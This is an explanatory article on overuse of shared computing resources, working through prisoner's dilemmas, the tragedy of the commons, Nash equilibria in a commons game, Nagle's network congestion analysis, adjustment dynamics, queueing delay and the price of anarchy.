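# Overuse of shared computing resources: prisoner's dilemmas and Nash equilibria

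## Why users of a shared computer get in each other's way

Users overuse a finite computing resource, such as a shared machine, network link or allowance, when together they load it more heavily than is good for them as a group. A user who takes more gets more work done, but most of the resulting delay falls on other people. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard accounts of such situations, both of which originated outside computing: the prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons.

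Users of a shared computer can run short of several resources. A processor runs programs in short turns, and each program's turns come less often as more programs compete for them. Memory holds a fixed amount of data, and when programs need more, the operating system moves some of the data to a much slower disk or shuts a program down. A network link carries a fixed number of bits per second, called its bandwidth, and data that arrives faster has to wait in a queue of limited length. Teams that pay for a language model may also share a budget of tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure use, so one member's long job can leave the rest with nothing until the budget renews.

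Suppose a server answers ten requests a second in order of arrival, a rule known as first in, first out (FIFO). One user submits fifty requests at once, and another sends a single request a moment later. The second user waits about five seconds for an answer that an idle server would have given in a tenth of a second, and the first user bears none of that delay.

A common-pool resource is one from which it is hard to exclude users and in which one user's consumption leaves less for the others. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) listed mainframe computers as an example, alongside fishing grounds, irrigation canals and parking garages. She distinguished the resource, in this case the mainframe, from the units that people take out of it, in this case processing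 time. Shared computers fit the definition a little loosely, because an administrator can keep strangers out with a password. But people who already have accounts cannot exclude one another, and the problem of overuse arises among them.

Ostrom also distinguished crowding a resource from destroying it. Too many cars on a bridge cause congestion, whereas too many boats in a fishery may wipe out the fish. Most computing resources are like the bridge, since an overloaded processor regains its full capacity once the load goes away. A token budget is different, because the tokens one user uses are gone for the rest of the period.

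### Two users of one server

Ruth and Omar share a server, and each chooses between light and heavy use. The payoffs below represent the value each gets from finished work, after allowing for delay. They come from a model in which every job is worth less the busier the server is. Each cell lists Ruth's payoff first.

| | Omar: light use | Omar: heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth: light use** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
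| **Ruth: heavy use** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

If both keep to light use, each gets 18. The total of 36 is the highest in the table, so light use by both is the social optimum, the pattern of use with the greatest total benefit.

Suppose Ruth switches to heavy use while Omar stays light. Ruth's payoff rises from 18 to 20, and Omar's falls from 18 to 15 because Omar's jobs take longer. Omar's loss of 3 is an externality, which is a gain or loss that one user's action causes for someone else. Ruth gains less than Omar loses, but Ruth considers only the gain when deciding. In the cell where Omar is the heavy user and Ruth the light one, Omar gets 20 and Ruth gets 15.

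A light user getting 15 can get 16 by becoming a heavy user too. This lowers the other user's payoff from 20 to 16, so their combined payoff falls from 35 to 32.

A user's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. If Omar uses the computer lightly, Ruth's best response is heavy use (20 against 18). If he uses it heavily, her best response is still heavy use (16 against 15). Heavy use is therefore a dominant strategy for Ruth, meaning a best response whatever the others do. The same calculation applies to Omar. Neither needs to know the other's intentions or payoffs to work this out.

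Heavy use by both users is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own action. If one user cut back alone, their payoff would fall from 16 to 15. No other cell is an equilibrium, because each has a light user who would gain by switching to heavy use.

Yet both users would rather have 18 than 16. If both switched from heavy to light use, that would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, but neither user can bring it about alone. No Pareto improvement is possible from any other cell, including those where only one user is heavy. Going from 20 and 15 to 18 each raises the total, but the heavy user loses 2 and has grounds to object.

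This kind of game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player has a dominant strategy, yet all do worse when all follow it than when none does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied one at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two arrested suspects. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs. A lone defector gets the most, followed by each of two cooperators, each of two defectors, and a lone cooperator. On the server, these payoffs are 20, 18, 16, and 15. Some authors also require that two cooperators each do at least as well as the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. Here that average is 17.5, so Ruth and Omar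 could not beat 18 by taking turns at heavy use.

Talking it over doesn't change the payoffs either. In the standard game, spoken agreements are not binding, as Ostrom explains in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of the same book. If Ruth and Omar promise each other light use, each can still gain 2 by breaking the promise.

### From two users to many

William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist, described a version with many users in lectures on population published in 1833. Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* quotes his question: "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" An owner who adds cattle to a private field that is already full gains nothing, because the new cattle eat grass that the owner's other animals would have had. On a common, most of the grass they eat would have gone to other owners' animals. Owners therefore keep adding cattle beyond the number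 they would keep on their own land.

In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin used Lloyd's pasture example in an article in *Science*. He called the pattern the tragedy of the commons and concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". The six-page article was mainly a plea for limits on human reproduction, but people remember it for one short passage about the herders.

Many writers have since treated the pasture as a prisoner's dilemma, and a small enough pasture can be one. Ostrom describes two herders on a meadow that can feed a certain number of animals well. Each can graze half that number or as many as look profitable. If both keep to half, they make 10 units of profit each, and if neither does, they make nothing. If only one keeps to half, that herder loses 1 and the other makes 11. These payoffs are in the same order as Ruth's and Omar's.

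A prisoner's dilemma differs from a tragedy of the commons. A prisoner's dilemma is a pattern of payoffs, and it need not involve a shared resource. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people each own a cap and prefer the other's, but would most like to have both. Each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does, so they don't swap, even though both would be happier if they did. The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a common-pool resource by users who each act in their own interest, which leaves them all worse off. More than one pattern of payoffs can lead to it.

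Users of a commons also choose how much to use, and they rarely want complete restraint. In the encyclopedia's model of a pasture, each herder has one cow and either grazes it or keeps it away. Total benefit is highest when some of the cows are grazing, because an empty pasture feeds nobody. An idle server is equally useless. Users have to find a good level of load and stay near it, and a table with two preset levels omits the search for that level.

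Taking more can also stop being the best response. Some servers crash and lose everyone's work once the load passes a limit. A user who knows that one more job would cross that limit does better to hold it back, so heavy use is not dominant. Voting games have a similar threshold. They produce a benefit only if enough people contribute, so a person whose contribution would reach the threshold has good reason to make it. Luc Bovens (2015) examined commons stories from Aristotle, Hume and a sixteenth-century Indian source, and found them closer to voting games than to prisoner's dilemmas.

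The number of users also affects whether they can tell who is slowing the server down. Omar can, but one of several thousand users usually cannot. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson defined groups of intermediate size by how noticeable each member's conduct is, rather than by how many members there are, and he thought it an open question whether such groups would act in their common interest.

Some network researchers use the term "tragedy of the commons" more strictly. *A mathematical model for the TCP Tragedy of the Commons* (López, del Rey Almansa and colleagues, 2005) sets two conditions for a game among senders on a network. However many senders already break the rules, one more must have an incentive to do so, and when all break them, each must end up with less than if all had complied. A game that meets both conditions is in effect a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Whether a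 given server or link meets them depends on its payoffs, not on whether it is called a commons.

### The problem reaches computer networks

John Nagle, a network engineer, brought the argument to computing in the mid-1980s, after watching networks fail. *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984) had described congestion collapse. When a network slows down enough, computers treat delayed packets (small, addressed blocks of data) as lost and send them again while the originals are still on their way. The copies add to the load until the network is carrying every packet several times.

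*On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (Nagle, 1985; RFC 970) starts with a thought experiment about a packet switch, which receives packets on some links and forwards them on others. Engineers of the time mostly saw congestion as a shortage of memory in the switch, so Nagle imagined a switch with unlimited memory and asked what would go wrong.

Packets on the Internet carry a time-to-live, once 15 seconds by default, after which a switch must discard them. If packets arrive at a switch faster than its outgoing link can carry them, and the switch serves them first in, first out, the queue grows until the wait is about as long as a packet's lifetime. The switch then discards the packets that have expired and sends on the rest, which have about one second left. The next switch must subtract at least one second from each packet's time-to-live, which leaves zero, so it discards them all.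 No data gets through, even though both switches are busy.

The assumption of unlimited memory is modest, because a switch with four links of 56 kilobits per second could never hold more than 420 kilobytes of unexpired packets. Nagle also tried to produce the effect on a real network by feeding a fast local network into a slow line, and got 916 packets into the queue. The connection failed before the queue reached its full length, so the test showed the build-up but not the final state. The proof also assumes that senders keep up a fixed rate however congested the network becomes. López and colleagues considered its assumptions very restrictive and its results therefore too pessimistic.

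The incentive to send too much exists even when the network does not collapse completely. Under first-in, first-out (FIFO) queuing, a computer that sends more packets gets more of the link, but when every computer does this, less traffic gets through in total. Nagle wrote that the best strategy for each computer was "strongly suboptimal for the network as a whole". He gave the prisoner's dilemma as an example of this and called the tragedy of the commons "a closer analogue". That choice was sound, since a network has many senders and each can vary its rate. He added that the same analysis applied to time-sharing systems, in which many people use one computer at once.

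Nagle noted that the network case is unusual because the players are computers running strategies programmed in advance. This does not guarantee good behaviour, because a manufacturer can tune the program to favour its own machines. Nagle already saw signs of this in one popular workstation maker's software. Telephone networks had faced the same problem with devices that rapidly redialled failed calls, and Brazil had banned such devices. Nagle proposed changing packet switches to keep a separate queue for each sender.

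### Ostrom's objection to inevitable ruin

Hardin's herders cannot usefully talk to one another or change the rules of the pasture. Ostrom objected that analysts had applied these assumptions to real places without checking them. People who share a fishery or a canal can often change their terms, unlike suspects in separate cells, who are stuck with the prosecutor's. Hardin later said that the title "The Tragedy of the Commons" should have referred to an unmanaged commons.

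Ostrom's *Reformulating the commons*, first presented in 1998, reports Wai Fung Lam's analysis of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some controlled by the farmers who used them and others by a government agency. Lam compared their physical condition, the water they delivered in different seasons and the crops they supported. The farmers' systems did significantly better on all three measures, although many had headworks of mud, trees and stones while government systems often had modern engineering. The comparison allowed for size, terrain and the number of farmers, but it was not an experiment, so some unmeasured advantage of the farmers' sites could account for part of the gap. It is still strong evidence against the claim that overuse is inevitable, because that claim rules out lasting success by the users themselves.

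Ostrom still thought the older theory generally predicted well where users cannot communicate effectively or are alienated from one another. The Nepali farmers had long-standing claims to the water, set their own rules, appointed monitors and punished people who took too much. Even then, their cooperation is a puzzle for the theory, because making and enforcing rules takes effort, and everyone benefits, including those who do none of the work.

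Nagle had reached a compatible view of networks. He thought that agreements to behave well are adequate among a few players but tend to break down as the number grows. Ten colleagues on a laboratory server can find out who is running what and complain in person, much as the farmers could. Senders whose packets meet at a busy switch mostly don't know that the others exist, so their position is much closer to that of Hardin's herders.

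## The commons game: when overuse is a prisoner's dilemma and when users settle

Ruth and Omar's payoffs come from the commons game, a model in which each user may take any share of a resource instead of choosing between light and heavy use. The server has a capacity of 1. Each user's payoff is their share multiplied by the unused fraction of the capacity. If Ruth takes 0.3 and Omar takes 0.2, half the capacity is unused, so Ruth gets 0.15 and Omar gets 0.1. If the shares add up to more than 1, everyone gets nothing.

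*Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, a set of lecture notes from the Dutch research centre CWI, solves the game for any number of users. George Mason University teaches the same game with shared bandwidth, where the network fails once total use reaches the limit. The idle fraction represents speed, since a job on a half-idle server finishes sooner than on a busier one and is worth more. The model assumes that this value falls linearly as the load rises, which keeps the algebra simple. In a real queue, delay stays small for longer and then climbs steeply.

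### What users take, and what would be best for them

Suppose the other users take t between them and Ruth takes s. Her payoff, s(1 − t − s), is zero if she takes either nothing or all that is left, and it peaks halfway between. Her best response is therefore (1 − t)/2, half of what the others leave.

In the working equilibrium, every user takes half of the capacity the others leave. The other half stays idle, so each user's share equals the idle fraction, and all the shares are therefore equal. With n users, the n shares and the idle part divide the capacity into n + 1 equal pieces. Each user takes 1/(n + 1) and receives a payoff of that share times the idle fraction, or 1/(n + 1)².

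The social optimum is the total use that maximizes the sum of the users' payoffs. If total use is T, that sum is T(1 − T), which is largest when T is 1/2. The group then receives 1/4, or 1/(4n) per user if they share equally.

| Users | Share each takes at equilibrium | Total use at equilibrium | Payoff each at equilibrium | Payoff each at the optimum | Optimum divided by equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
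| 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 67% | 0.111 | 0.125 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 91% | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 25.5 |

A person alone on the server uses half of it, which is also the optimum. Two users lose little by acting separately, but with ten users the optimum is worth about three times as much as the equilibrium. The loss comes from an externality, because when ten users have equal shares, nine tenths of the slowdown from any extra use falls on other people.

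The optimum fixes how much the users should take in total but not how they should divide it, so users who agree on the total can still disagree about the split. Ruth could take half the server and Omar nothing, and their combined payoff would still be 1/4, though Omar would be worse off than at the equilibrium. For both to gain, each needs more than 2/9 of the capacity. Since the shares add up to 1/2, each has to lie between 2/9 and 5/18.

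The game also has much worse equilibria. Suppose ten users each take 1/9. Any nine of them fill the server, so everyone gets nothing, and no user can get it working again by cutting back alone, even to zero. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium. CWI finds no equilibria besides such collapsed ones and the one at 1/(n + 1). A collapsed equilibrium is weak, because a user who cuts back loses nothing. The server recovers if just two of the ten users reduce their shares to 1/36.

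### Two fixed levels or a free choice

Suppose an administrator allows Ruth and Omar to choose only between a share of 1/4, which is half the optimal load, and a share of 1/3, which is the equilibrium share.

- If both take 1/4, half the server is idle and each gets 1/8, or 18/144.
- If one takes 1/3 and the other 1/4, then 5/12 is idle. The heavy user gets 5/36, or 20/144, and the light user gets 5/48, or 15/144.
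- If both take 1/3, each gets 1/9, or 16/144.

Multiplied by 144, these are the payoffs in Ruth and Omar's original table, so the restricted game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The full game is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because no share is best whatever the other users do. A user's best share shrinks as others take more. If Omar takes 1/4, Ruth's best response is 3/8, but if he takes 1/2, it is only 1/4. In the second case, taking 1/4 earns her 9/144 and taking 1/3 earns her 8/144, so light use is better for her than heavy use. CWI accordingly calls the many-player prisoner's dilemma "too crude" a model of the tragedy of the commons. Both games still have an equilibrium that is worse for both users than an outcome they could reach together.

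### When many users face a dilemma

López and colleagues' two conditions, that each user always gains by taking more and that everyone loses when all do it, extend the prisoner's dilemma to any number of users. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Large Collaborative Resource Sharing*, Ranganathan, Ripeanu and colleagues apply the economist Thomas Schelling's fuller list of conditions to computing. Everyone has the same two choices, taking more or showing restraint, and the same payoffs. Taking more is better for each person whatever the rest do, but everyone is better off when more of the others show restraint. Finally, if enough people show restraint, and it takes more than one, they do better than they would if nobody did.

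The commons game meets all of these conditions if each of ten users may choose either light use, 1/20 (a tenth of the optimal load), or heavy use, 1/11 (the equilibrium share). In thousandths, each user gets 25 if all are light users and 8.3 if all are heavy. A lone heavy user gets 41.7, and a lone light user gets 6.6. Schelling's critical number here is only two, because two light users among eight heavy ones get 8.6 each, slightly more than the 8.3 they would get if all ten were heavy. Either of the two could still raise their own payoff to 12 by going back to heavy use.

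The condition about universal overuse fails when a resource has a fixed output and users divide it without waste. Suppose a processor has 100 units of time and gives every running program an equal part. If Ruth and Omar run one program each, each gets 50 units. If Ruth runs ten, she gets about 91 and Omar about 9. If both run ten, each gets 50 again. Running ten programs is a dominant strategy, but neither user is worse off when both do it. They are only competing over shares, so one user's gain is exactly the other's loss.

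Waste turns the contest into a dilemma. If the processor loses 10 units of time to switching for every batch of ten programs, two heavy users get 40 each. If only one is heavy, that user gets about 82 and the light user about 8, which puts the payoffs in the order of a prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, a rush to spend a token budget hurts the whole team when people use tokens on things of little value before their colleagues can spend them. If every token goes to equally useful work, the rush changes only who does the work.

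*Concave Pro-rata Games* (2023) studies a general family of such games, in which a pool yields an amount that depends on total input and each player receives a share proportional to their own input. In the commons game the amount is T(1 − T), and in the processor without waste it is always 100. When the yield is a concave function, meaning that each extra unit of input adds no more than the one before, no player ever does better sharing the pool than using it alone.

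### Other patterns of use

A small change in the numbers can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a different game. The second row of the table below shows the payoffs, again multiplied by 144, if Ruth and Omar may each take 1/4 or 5/12 and everything else stays the same. The last two rows show invented payoffs for servers that behave differently.

| Game | Both light | Heavy user facing a light one | Light user facing a heavy one | Both heavy |
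|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (heavy use is 1/3) | 18 | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Chicken (heavy use is 5/12) | 18 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Assurance | 18 | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| Spare capacity | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 |

In chicken, named after a contest between drivers who head straight for each other, the best response to heavy use is light use. The game has two equilibria, each with one heavy and one light user, and each person prefers to be the heavy one. A person can therefore gain by committing to heavy use first. If Ruth sets up a script that always takes 5/12 and tells Omar that she cannot stop it, his best response is light use. In the prisoner's dilemma, the script would gain her nothing, since Omar would be a heavy user anyway.

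An assurance game has one equilibrium in which everyone shows restraint and another in which nobody does. Reservations on a cluster can work like this. People who expect to find a free machine when they need one have no reason to take the trouble of holding one overnight, but they do if they expect others to hold theirs. With two users, a believable promise of light use is enough for both to keep their use light, which is not true in the prisoner's dilemma. When there is spare capacity, heavy use harms nobody, and the best outcome is heavy use by both.

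CWI's notes also describe a game in which people either use a common resource or stay away. Staying away is worth 0.1, which could represent doing the work slowly on a laptop. When m people use the resource, each of them gets 1.1 − 0.1m. If twenty people have access, nine or ten use it at equilibrium. An eleventh user would get nothing, so that person stays away, as in the game of chicken. The group's total payoff at equilibrium is at most 2.9, compared with 4.5 if only five people used the resource.

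The same game with nine people shows that overuse does not require a prisoner's dilemma. Each person gets at least 0.2 from using the resource, whatever the others do, so all nine use it. Each then gets 0.2, more than the 0.1 they would get if everyone stayed away, so the game fails López and colleagues' second condition for a prisoner's dilemma. But the resource is still overused, because the nine receive 1.8 in total and would receive 3.4 if four of them stayed away.

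Users may also have to choose which server to use rather than how much to take. *Statics and dynamics of selfish interactions in distributed service systems* (Altarelli, Braunstein and Dall'Asta, 2014) models servers that accept users until they are full. Each user values some servers more than others, and the quality of service does not fall as a server fills up. A user who moves to a server with room harms no one already there, so any move that benefits the mover also raises the total benefit to users. The social optimum is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and there is no prisoner's dilemma.

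Users can still get stuck in a poor equilibrium. In the paper's small example, three users get 1, 3 and 1 at the best equilibrium. At another, they get 2, 0 and 1 because the first user has filled the server that the second needs and has no reason to leave. In larger systems, poor equilibria far outnumbered good ones, but users who took turns choosing their best available server usually reached a good one. They were more likely to reach a poor one if the servers were nearly full at the start.

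### Holding machines back from a pool

A shared resource can also run short because people contribute too little to it. Ranganathan and colleagues studied computing grids, where organisations pool their machines or data, and peer-to-peer networks, where people download files from one another. A shared file benefits everybody, but the person who shares it gives up bandwidth whenever somebody downloads it. On Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, 70% of users shared no files, and the top 1% of sharing hosts met half of all requests.

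The model has 100 users with one file each, and ten downloads in each period. Each user's benefit is the logarithm of the number of files available, so each additional file adds less than the last. Contributors' net benefit is reduced by ten divided by the number of contributors. With natural logarithms, each user nets about 4.5 if all 100 contribute. A user who withdraws nets about 4.6, and this small gain starts the decline. When only ten contributors remain, they net 1.3 each and everyone else nets 2.3. Each of the ten would still do better by withdrawing, and in the model's equilibrium nobody contributes.

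That prediction is too pessimistic for Gnutella, where three in ten users shared. The model leaves out altruism and assumes that everyone has the same costs, but it correctly predicts too little sharing. This is the reverse of the earlier dilemma, because users are tempted to withhold resources rather than overuse them.

Ranganathan and colleagues also analysed a remedy in which people may download only from those who offer no more files than they do, so someone who offers few files has few to choose from. In the model, this rule moves the equilibrium to full sharing when access to more files is valuable enough. When people care little about extra files, only some of them contribute more.

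### Whether users reach the equilibrium

In a prisoner's dilemma, users can find the equilibrium without help because each has a dominant strategy. In the full commons game, Ruth has to judge what the others will take. With one other user, she can work it out. Neither has a reason to take more than 1/2, so at least 1/2 is left for the other, and neither should take less than half of that, which is 1/4. By the same reasoning, neither should then take more than 3/8, nor less than 5/16, and repeating these steps narrows the range to 1/3. With three users, this reasoning can't rule out any share from zero to 1/2, because the two others might take 1/2 each and fill the server.

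Most users would watch the load and adjust to it anyway. Economists study this kind of adjustment with a model of competing firms that Augustin Cournot published in 1838, and its simplest version is equivalent to the commons game. Firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls linearly as total output rises. A firm's output corresponds to a user's share, and its profit per unit corresponds to the idle fraction. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Network Models* gives the same best responses for two firms and the same equilibrium of 1/3 each.

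A duopoly example from William & Mary, an American university, has the same proportions as Ruth and Omar's game. Two firms that agree to produce 14.5 units each earn 420.5 apiece, while at the equilibrium of 19.33 units each earns about 374. If only one firm breaks the agreement, it produces 21.75 units and earns 473. The three outputs are in the ratio of 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8. Unlike overuse of a server, however, overproduction by firms benefits outsiders, because customers pay a lower price. CWI therefore notes that the firms' optimum may not be desirable.

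Suppose that every day, all users switch to their best response to the previous day's load. Two users who start from an idle server each take 1/2 of its capacity, then 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, getting closer to 1/3 with each step. Three users who start at 0.2 each alternate between 0.3 and 0.2 indefinitely. Ten users who start at 0.1 each, only slightly above their equilibrium share, drop to 0.05. The next day they respond to the half-empty server by taking 0.275 each, which brings the total load to nearly three times its capacity.

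With n users, each round multiplies the gap between total load and its equilibrium level by −(n − 1)/2. For two users the factor is −1/2, so the gap halves and changes sign. For three it is −1, so the gap never shrinks, and for four it is −1.5, so the gap grows. R. D. Theocharis published this result in 1960. Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz note in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered* that Tord Palander had published a more general version in Swedish in 1939.

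Cánovas and his co-authors then studied what happens when the swings bring output to zero, which it cannot fall below. With five or more identical firms, almost every starting point leads to the same two-step cycle. In one period every firm produces as much as it would if it were alone in the market, and in the next they all produce nothing.

In Cournot's game, a firm that sells into a glut loses money, so it stops. In the commons game, a user of a failed server has no reason to change their request, because they get nothing whatever they ask for. Ten users requesting 0.275 each are therefore already in one of the collapsed equilibria, two days after starting with nearly the right requests.

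### Why taking turns works

The same ten users do much better if they adjust one at a time. Starting from 0.1 each, which fills the server exactly, the first user cuts to 0.05, the second to 0.075 and the third to 0.0875. Total use goes from 1 to 0.95, 0.925 and 0.9125, and with further turns it settles at 10/11. The early movers cut back furthest and raise their shares again later.

This works because the commons game has a potential function, a single number for the whole pattern of use that rises whenever a user makes a change for their own benefit. If Ruth takes x and Omar takes y, and the server is not overloaded, the potential is

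x + y − x² − y² − xy.

When Ruth changes x, her payoff and the potential change by the same amount, and the same is true of Omar and y. Any move that raises the mover's own payoff therefore also raises the potential, which is highest at x = y = 1/3. If both move at once, each change would raise the potential on its own, but together they can take the pair past the maximum to where the potential falls again.

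Total benefit is x + y − x² − y² − 2xy. This subtracts xy twice, once for the delay Ruth causes Omar and once for the delay he causes her, while the potential subtracts it only once. When users' choices maximize the potential, the load is therefore heavier than the one that is best for them as a group.

In 1973, Robert Rosenthal found a potential function for congestion games, in which people choose among resources and each resource's value to a user depends only on how many people use it. He used the function to prove that these games always have an equilibrium in which nobody needs to choose at random. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied potential games in general in 1996. If each player in such a game has finitely many actions, players who improve their positions one at a time must reach an equilibrium, because each improvement raises the potential, which cannot rise for ever. Kukushkin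 (2005), in *"Strategic Supplements" in Games with Polylinear Interactions*, proved a related result for a class of games in which the others' choices affect a player only through a single total.

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists when each player's payoff is a concave function of that player's own action, given a suitable range of choices. A stricter form of concavity guarantees that there is only one. The commons game meets both requirements as long as total use cannot exceed capacity. If the server can fail, a user's payoff falls to zero as their share grows and then stays there. That payoff is not concave, so Rosen's guarantee of a single equilibrium no longer applies and the collapsed equilibria become possible. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity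 Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, extended Rosen's stricter condition to prove uniqueness in some other games.

Users don't need to take strict turns to settle. Puu and Panchuk (2009) studied firms that can expand only when they renew their equipment, and found the equilibrium stable if no more than two firms renew in the same period and wages are not too high. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) covers markets where some firms react to the last period's output and others are more sophisticated, and includes Theocharis's threshold of three firms as a special case.

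Users can also settle if they adjust cautiously. Theocharis's result depends on everyone moving all the way to their best response, and Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) note that McManus and Quandt corrected it as early as 1961. If all the users move only a fraction of the way, total load still converges as long as the fraction is below 4/(n + 1). Ten users who each move a third of the way would reach their equilibrium, even if they all moved at the same time.

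People who share a laboratory server mostly change their usage at different times and by small amounts, so convergence is plausible. Programs that read the load on the same schedule and react in full are closer to Theocharis's case. Old readings have a similar effect, since users who respond to yesterday's load cannot see what others have changed today.

### How much concern for others it would take

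Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, offer a way to measure how much selfish users would have to care about the group to stop overloading a server. They add a multiple of the group's total benefit to each player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest multiple that makes a social optimum a Nash equilibrium.

In Ruth and Omar's table, if Ruth switches to heavy use while Omar stays light, she gains 2 and the group's total payoff falls by 1. She will therefore stay with light use only if at least twice that total is added to her own payoff, so the selfishness level is 2. In the version with ten users and two fixed levels, the same calculation gives 10.

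For the full commons game, Apt and Schäfer proved that the selfishness level is infinite. Suppose Ruth and Omar each take 1/4 and Ruth adds 0.01. She gains 0.0024 and the group loses 0.0001, a ratio of 24. If she adds only 0.001, the ratio is 249, and it grows without limit as the addition shrinks. This happens because total benefit is flat at its peak, so a slight excess barely reduces it, while Ruth's own payoff is still rising. However much weight she gives to the group's benefit, a small enough addition is still worth making.

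Apt and Schäfer take this to mean that no amount of concern for the group's welfare will lead players to choose a social optimum. That is true of the exact optimum, but it makes the problem sound more hopeless than it is. The selfishness level is infinite because players can take ever smaller extra amounts. They also proved that every potential game with a finite number of actions has a finite selfishness level. If Ruth and Omar had to choose whole hundredths of the server, their game's level would be 24.

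Moderate concern for others also brings users close to the optimum. Suppose each of ten users maximizes their own payoff plus the group's total benefit, and so cares half as much about each other user as about themselves. Setting each user's marginal gain to zero gives a total load of 20/31, or about 65% of capacity, compared with 91% for purely selfish users. The group then receives about 92% of the greatest possible benefit, up from 33%.

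## Queueing models: where selfish users settle and what it costs

The commons game assumes that a job's value falls linearly as the server fills up. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a more realistic relation between load and delay. Its simplest standard model is the M/M/1 queue, in which one server handles jobs that arrive at random times and need random amounts of work. The 1 is the number of servers, and the two Ms stand for "memoryless", meaning that the time since the last arrival doesn't help predict when the next job will come, and the time already spent on a job doesn't help predict how much longer it will take.

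The mean delay in this model, from a job's arrival to its completion, is 1/(capacity − load), with both measured in jobs per second. A server that can handle ten requests a second takes 0.1 seconds per request when nearly idle. The mean delay is 0.2 seconds at five requests a second, 0.5 at eight, 1 at nine and 10 at 9.9.

Delay rises this steeply because requests arrive unevenly. If they came at regular intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a second, none would wait, even at 9.9 requests a second. Random requests come in bunches, and the server can clear the resulting backlog only with its spare capacity. When it has almost none, the backlog lasts a long time.

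Most of the delay that an extra request adds at a busy server is an externality, because it falls on other requests. If the load on this server rises from eight requests a second to nine, the extra request takes 1 second, and the other eight each take half a second longer, for a total of 4 seconds. For a small increase in load, the share of the added delay that falls on other requests equals the fraction of capacity in use, so at 90% load it is 90%.

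### How much to send to one server

In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker analysed users who share one such server and choose how fast to send it jobs. Let the server's capacity be one job a second, r a user's rate and R the total rate. Under FIFO, everyone's jobs have the same mean delay, 1/(1 − R). A user's average queue, c, is the average number of that user's jobs waiting or in service, which equals the user's rate times the mean delay, or r/(1 − R).

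Suppose each user's benefit is r − c/4, so that a finished job is worth 1 and each second of delay reduces that value by 1/4. The group's total benefit is then R − R/(4(1 − R)), which is largest when R is 0.5. At that load the mean delay is 2 seconds, so each job is worth 0.5 after allowing for delay, and the group receives 0.25 per second.

A selfish user compares the value of one more job with the delay it brings to that user alone. The cost is a quarter of

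1/(1 − R) + r/(1 − R)².

The first term is the new job's delay, and the second is the extra delay to the user's other jobs. A planner acting for the group would replace r with R in the second term, because the new job slows everybody's work. If n equal users each send jobs until the sum of the two terms reaches 1, the idle fraction u satisfies 4nu² − (n − 1)u − 1 = 0. Solving this gives the equilibria below.

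| Users | Load at equilibrium | Mean delay (seconds) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 2.4 | 0.235 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 3.3 | 0.128 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 3.9 | 0.021 |
| Very many | 0.75 | 4.0 | 0 |

The benefit vanishes because a user with very few jobs has almost no other work of their own to slow down, so they send another job whenever its value outweighs its own delay. Users stop only when the delay reaches 4 seconds, which cancels out the value of the job. The server then finishes 50% more jobs than at the optimum, but since all jobs have the same mean delay, none has any net value, and users would be no worse off without the server.

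As users multiply, the benefit disappears at a load of 75% here, rather than near 100% as in the commons game, because delay makes jobs worthless well before the server is full. More patient users would fill the server further. If each second of delay reduced a job's value by only 1/100, the best load would be 90%, and very many users would settle at 99%, again with no benefit left.

With two users, the model contains a prisoner's dilemma much like Ruth and Omar's. Suppose each user chooses either a light rate of 0.25, which is half the optimal load, or a heavy rate of 0.289, the equilibrium rate. If both are light, each gets a payoff of 0.125. If both are heavy, each gets 0.118. If only one is heavy, that user gets 0.132 and the light user gets 0.114.

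Shenker allowed users to differ in how much they mind delay and did not add up their benefits, because different users' satisfaction can't be measured in a common unit. His result doesn't require a sum. A FIFO equilibrium is never Pareto optimal, meaning that some other feasible pattern of rates and queues would make at least one user better off and none worse off.

Reaching the equilibrium can also be harder than in the commons game. Shenker showed that when more than two identical users adjust their rates at once, simple adjustment methods can be unstable. In the example above, if three users switch to their best responses at the same time, any small gap from the equilibrium grows by about 35% each round, whereas in the commons game with three users it stays the same size.

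### The price of anarchy

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, asked how much performance a system loses when nobody coordinates its users. They proposed measuring this loss by dividing the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium by the cost at the social optimum. A ratio of 1 means that selfish choices cause no loss. They first called this the coordination ratio. The journal version, *Worst-case equilibria* (2009), uses the now-standard name, the price of anarchy.

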